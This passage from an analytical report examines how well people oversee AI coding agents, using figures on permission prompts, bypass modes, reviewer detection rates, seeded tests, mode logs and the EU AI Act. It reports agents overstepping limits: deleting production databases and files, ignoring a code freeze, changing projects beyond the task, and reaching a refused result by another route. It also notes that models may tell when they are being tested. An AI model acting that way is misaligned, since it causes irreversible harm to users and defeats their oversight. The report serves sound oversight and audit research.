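| An unexpected request | Check it more carefully | 64% |
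| Too little time, fatigue or too much information | Sometimes reduce or skip reading the agent's reasoning | 42% |
| Experience with permission requests over time | Have become less careful | 34% |
| An agent that has been reliable so far | Oversee it less closely | 32% |

Nobody can read everything, so it is sensible to adjust oversight to risk, but this works only when the user recognises the risk. Crane's token seemed to be for web domains, and PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. Trust based on past reliability has a similar weakness, because an agent that has handled 200 harmless steps correctly may still fail on a rare dangerous one.

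Time pressure can override all of this. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. A permission prompt is just as visible under a tight deadline, so this is evidence for the view that control depends on people's time and incentives.

Interviewees also described problems that permissions did not prevent. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well, which its permissions allowed. Another refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it continue by a different route and could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. A user can deny one command but may have no way to rule out every other way of reaching the same result.

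Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The answers are also self-reports, and many people who believe they read commands carefully may still miss a dangerous one. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only about 14% of clearly dangerous commands.

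Letting users write their own rules in advance may not solve this either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either approval of each action or automatic review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

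### When "user error" is a fair description

One could reasonably blame the users. Lemkin kept working on a live system after the agent had repeatedly ignored the freeze. PocketOS left a powerful token in an ordinary file, and the newest backup it could restore by itself was three months old. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no remote copy. Vendors' terms also leave customers responsible for much of what agents do.

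Madden (2026) argues the opposite in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calling such losses "tool failures" because people should be able to hand database work to an agent safely. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools and would benefit if customers accepted this view.

Whether "user error" is a fair label depends on what the person could have known when making the choice. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. That user knowingly removed a protection and left it off, so the label is fair, although a protection that switched itself back on after the clean-up might have saved the files. The label is much less fair to Crane, who chose a token without any warning of what it could do.

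The label is even vaguer when an agent inherits someone's access. In the Kiro case, the "user" might be the engineer who started the agent, the administrator who configured the role, or the managers who let AI tools use their staff's full permissions. Training the engineer would not reduce the role's permissions. An engineer may also have wide access for years and safely use only a small part of it, then pass all of it to an agent that works faster and has less information about what the system is for.

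The test proposed earlier for bypasses, which keeps the person's mistake and changes the setting, works here too. If Railway had delayed deletions through its API, as it already did on its website, Crane could have undone the deletion. If Replit had separated the databases, its agent would have wiped test data instead. A narrower role would probably have stopped Kiro's deletion. All three changes were feasible beforehand.

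Amazon came close to this view when it explained a later series of outages. Internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. It again blamed user error, but added that its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

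## How a claim of human oversight could be audited

Amazon and its employees disagree about why Kiro deleted part of a live service, and outsiders can't tell who is right because nobody has published the engineer's settings or a record of who approved what. Accounts of the Tornado shootdown conflict over the battery's mode for a similar reason. An auditor checking the claim that a person oversees a system needs records of its settings and approvals before an accident happens.

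Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is hard to measure directly because serious accidents are rare, so a year without one may be luck. An auditor can instead measure coverage and the detection rate, which together determine how many dangerous actions people stop.

The audit has to cover the system as configured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an AI agent as a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment it acts in and the person or institution that gives it authority. A certificate for the model alone would be little use, since the same model may wait for approval under one setting and act at once under another. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

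### Six questions and the evidence for each

| Question | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which modes exist? | The manual, checked against menus and configuration files | A manual may omit a mode, as Tesla's omitted the hidden setting that removed prompts |
| Which mode is the default? | A fresh installation and a settings export from the machines in use | An update or reset may change it the next day |
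| Who can change the mode? | The list of access rights, and an attempt to change it from an ordinary account | Shared passwords and physical keys are not on the list |
| How long was each mode in force? | A log of mode changes | Hours don't show how many actions took place in each mode |
| How often did people intervene? | Records of approvals, refusals and interruptions | Few refusals may mean a careless reviewer or a reliable machine |
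| Do people catch what they should? | Seeded tests | People may recognise the tests, or try harder during them |

Farrag and Saber had to infer most of the defaults in their study from vendors' manuals. An auditor can avoid this by opening a new account, changing nothing and recording what the product does. The auditor should also try each important kind of action, because a setting's label can be wrong. For example, the "Needs approval" setting let Claude create an email draft without asking.

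Interviews are a poor substitute for a settings export. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, asked whether they required approval before risky actions, but not about allow rules. A developer could truthfully answer yes and still have a rule that lets most shell commands run without approval.

A central settings file can make the auditor's work much easier. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used one to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for all 550 of its employees. But a default only sets the mode in which a session starts, so the auditor should also press the keys that change the mode and see whether the software allows the change.

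A log of mode changes needs to record the time of each change, the old and new modes, the software version and the person responsible. The auditor then has to match the log with the system's actions. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its hours in a mode that requires approval, but attempts half of its consequential actions in the other 10%. Only 50% of its consequential actions are covered by the approval requirement, although a report based on hours would put coverage at 90%.

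The record should also identify whether a person, an allow rule or a classifier allowed each action. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend recording the specific rule that authorised each of an agent's actions. Software makers already have tools, such as Sigstore, that can establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but Farrag and Saber point out that none of them establishes that a person reviewed the change. These tools make a record harder to fake, but the record is the same whether a person approved the change carefully or without thinking.

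Counts of interventions are the easiest evidence to misread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, proposes comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. By its standard, an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That holds only after enough decisions. If the machine errs with probability *e*, then over *n* decisions

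chance that a perfect reviewer finds nothing to overrule = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If an automated system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong on average, a reviewer who catches every error still has a 61% chance of finding none in 500 decisions, so a record with no objections is no cause for suspicion. Over 5,000 decisions that chance falls to 0.7%, and a reviewer who has still never objected has probably stopped checking.

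A long run of approvals doesn't show that people trust the agent. Salerno and colleagues suggest that it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A large number of refusals doesn't prove that a check works, either. Anthropic says its classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

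*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have studied it or been away from the screen.

### Seeded tests in airports and elsewhere

Records alone can't show whether people catch what they should, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions they missed. In a seeded test, the tester adds a known number of harmless imitations of dangerous cases to normal work and counts the misses.

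Airports routinely test whether security officers spot weapons in X-ray images of bags. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* notes that officers decide within seconds. Real bombs and guns are rare, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the officer flags the bag, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the technique. Airports use it to keep officers practised and to identify those who miss too much.

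The artificial images sometimes look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues had officers rate a representative sample for visual flaws and implausible scenarios. An officer who learns to spot the flaws will score well on the test without getting better at finding real weapons.

Threat image projection also tests only the officer's work at the X-ray screen. Undercover tests, in which people carry imitation weapons through the checkpoint, also cover the metal detector and the body search. ABC News reported in 2015 that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. An officer who does well with projected images may therefore work at a checkpoint that misses nearly all banned items.

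The number of seeds also affects the result. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in *Nature* in 2005, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. An auditor who puts ten dangerous commands into an hour's work will probably measure a higher detection rate than the same reviewers achieve in an ordinary week.

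A seeded test also needs plenty of legitimate requests, since a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect detection rate but bring work to a halt. The study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mixed legitimate requests with ones that should be refused. In it, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on an agent's proposed actions, using one of four displays, two of which arranged the same facts differently. An auditor could copy this design to find out whether a low score is due to the reviewers or the display.

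It can be hard to decide what counts as a dangerous action. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which people approve or refuse an agent's commands. Some of the prompts were ambiguous. One command read a settings file where only some developers store passwords, so it was a leak for some players and harmless for others. Seeds should therefore be commands that everyone in the organisation would agree to refuse.

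Players of that game caught about two-thirds of threats, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. The participants and commands differed, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that people playing a game about threats are looking for them. Results from ordinary work would be more useful than either figure. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

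The imitation must also be harmless, as in Anthropic's experiment. In air defence, a false track on a live console could lead a crew to fire, or to dismiss a real missile as a test, so such tests should be run in simulators.

### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its developers oversee their coding agents because the agents ask before they act. An auditor who had no better data could start with Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so at most about 75% of dangerous actions led to a prompt, if those actions were spread evenly across sessions. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Then

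share stopped = 0.75 × 0.136 = 0.102

Developers would stop about 10% of dangerous actions. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Coverage | Detection rate | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions are spread evenly | 75% | 13.6% | 10% |
| Half of them happen in bypass sessions | 50% | 13.6% | 7% |
| They are spread evenly, but all come late in long sessions | 75% | 5% | 4% |
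| Nobody uses bypass mode | 100% | 13.6% | 14% |
| They are spread evenly, and reviewers catch 90% | 75% | 90% | 68% |

Banning bypass mode would add less than four percentage points to the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop, provided the extra prompts didn't make them more careless. Better detection by reviewers would add far more, but even perfect reviewers could stop only 75% as long as a quarter of dangerous actions never reach a person. The share that reached a person was probably below 75%, because many users had also written allow rules that let commands run without a prompt.

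Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some were failures of coverage and others of detection, so an organisation that measured only one would miss many of these cases.

The figure of 13.6% comes from 143 refusals in 1,053 trials. For a share *p* measured in *n* trials, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) = 0.021

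The detection rate is therefore 13.6%, give or take about two points, and the share stopped is between 8.6% and 11.7%. These ranges account only for chance in who took part and which commands they saw, not for the bigger uncertainty about whether paid testers behave like the company's own developers.

A company that claims a 90% detection rate needs a fairly long test to support it. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% will catch *n* seeds in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that probability must be below 5%:

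0.9²⁸ = 5.2%, but 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors, reviewers must catch 29 planted errors in a row. Ten in a row is too few, because a reviewer who catches only 80% of errors would do that about one time in nine. At the same confidence level, showing a catch rate of at least 95% requires 59 in a row, and showing at least 99% requires 299.

Good reviewers can easily fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of dangerous actions has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A longer test can allow for mistakes, since 45 catches out of 46 also support a claim of 90%. But the auditor has to fix the length in advance and see every attempt. A team that catches exactly 90%, just short of the standard, has a 38% chance of passing the 29-seed test at least once in ten attempts.

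The planted test cases must also resemble the dangers that the claim covers. Catching 29 attempts to delete a database is no evidence that someone would notice an attempt to send a password outside the company.

### Recorders that log who was driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, already requires one kind of mode log in cars with automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road, but the driver must take over when the system signals. Each car must keep the log on a recorder, which the regulation calls a data storage system for automated driving.

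The recorder logs each time the system is switched on or off, and whether the driver took over with a button, the steering wheel or a pedal. It also logs requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious faults. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to a second and, where relevant, a reason. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in the car at that moment, to tell whether an update had changed how the system behaved.

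Records like these could settle many disputes about which mode was active. Many of the Autopilot crashes that followed an unintended override happened within seconds of it, and timestamps accurate to a second would show that sequence. However, Regulation 157 doesn't cover Autopilot, because the driver has to supervise it all the time.

The car's recorder logs whether the system or a person was driving, but not who that person was or where they were looking. Its log can show, for example, that the car asked the driver to take over at 14:03:07, but not whether the driver understood the request. When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. National law determines who may read the data.

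An AI agent or a safety controller could keep a similar log with very little storage, much as process plants record their bypasses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act contains the most detailed general law on human oversight. Four of its articles bear on an audit, all of them for systems that the law classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it operates.
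- Article 13 requires the provider, usually the maker, to supply instructions that cover the system's limits, the measures for human oversight and how to collect the logs.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the instructions, give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

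None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

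The four articles don't mention default settings. Article 14 lets the provider build an oversight measure into the system or leave it for the customer to carry out. A provider might therefore sell a system with its approval mode off and instruct the customer to turn it on. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept that. Someone reading the instructions should at least learn that the mode exists, because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures.

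Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log of mode changes either. It specifies what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, which must record when each use began and ended and who checked the result. A regulator could argue that a switch from approval to veto control affects risk and so belongs in any system's log, but that reading could be disputed.

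An update that counts as a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system complies. The term covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. An update that removed a required approval step would probably qualify, unless the provider had described the change in the original assessment. A customer who turns off an approval step against the instructions breaches Article 26 instead.

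The law applies to few of the systems in the cases above. It excludes AI used only for military purposes, and cars have their own approval rules. Farrag and Saber note that the law's classification does not place coding agents among high-risk systems. Classification depends on intended use, so an agent sold for ranking job applicants could be high-risk even if it ran on the same model as a coding agent. If Article 26 did apply to coding agents, a customer could not rely on GitHub's audit log for the records, because GitHub deletes Git events from it after seven days.

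The Act also sets no minimum rate for catching mistakes. A provider has to make effective oversight possible, and the customer has to appoint competent people, but neither has to show that those people catch mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that every legal regime it examines relies on human oversight, including Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. It also describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made all the decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Giving them an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparities.

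### The outside auditors promised in the United States

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September. Each agreed to hire outside auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

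The White House's brief description of the auditors' job is "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published commitments don't mention operating modes, default settings or whether anyone reads permission prompts. An auditor could fulfil them by testing a model in a laboratory without installing the product that customers use.

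The commitment on internal controls comes closer. The companies are to monitor their models "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An agent's access depends largely on its permissions, so a thorough auditor would have good reason to ask for the permission settings. But the wording may refer only to the companies' own systems, and nothing obliges an auditor to look at a customer's. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

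Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could agree on a narrow scope with a friendly firm, get a favourable report and let customers mistake it for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

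Desai also praises a new scheme that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Even quarterly tests can miss a change of settings. Anthropic's two changes to Claude Code's default mode came about six weeks apart, so both could fall between two tests. An auditor could therefore require the company to report every change to a default when it happens.

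### Cost, privacy, secrecy and performing for the test

Seeded tests take time. If an auditor hides one seed among every 200 prompts, 29 seeds require 5,800 prompts. A developer who sees 50 prompts a day would need 116 working days, while a team of ten would need 12. The team test supports a claim about the team as a whole, so one careless member could go unnoticed. Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller firms. But exporting the settings is much cheaper and would reveal that a quarter of sessions skip the prompts. A small firm could check its settings every month and save seeded tests for the few actions that could ruin it.

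*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who can scrutinise an assessment and which results trigger action. Deciding this beforehand also saves money, because measuring a detection rate is of little use if nobody will act on it.

Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Managers may use a log of how quickly each employee approves each prompt to monitor staff and punish slow workers, which would encourage the quick clicking that the audit is meant to find. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting results for teams, deleting names after a short period and recording decisions instead of screens. The list of events in Regulation 157 shows how little data is needed, since it includes neither the car's location nor any video. But team averages can't identify individuals who need training, and finding them is among the main reasons airports test their officers.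 Staff and managers would have to agree on using individual results for training before the tests began.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. An enemy who knew when a battery was in automatic mode, or which flight paths its software treated as missiles, could exploit it. Inspectors with security clearance could still examine the full logs and publish only how many simulator tests crews had passed, or whether the recorders worked. But none of the recorders was working in the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18, so even an inspector with full clearance would have had no recordings to examine.

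The last objection is that people behave better when they know about a test. Anthropic's testers did badly even though they knew they were being evaluated, though knowing about the seeds would probably have helped them more. But if seeds appear at random all year, the extra care is a benefit, because reviewers must treat every request as a possible test. The distortion is worst when an auditor comes for one announced week and the staff relax afterwards.

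Software reviewers may also behave differently when tested. In a consensus report on AI safety research organised by Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They also note that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to verify. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a classifier therefore still needs seeded tests, and the seeds have to look real to the classifier.
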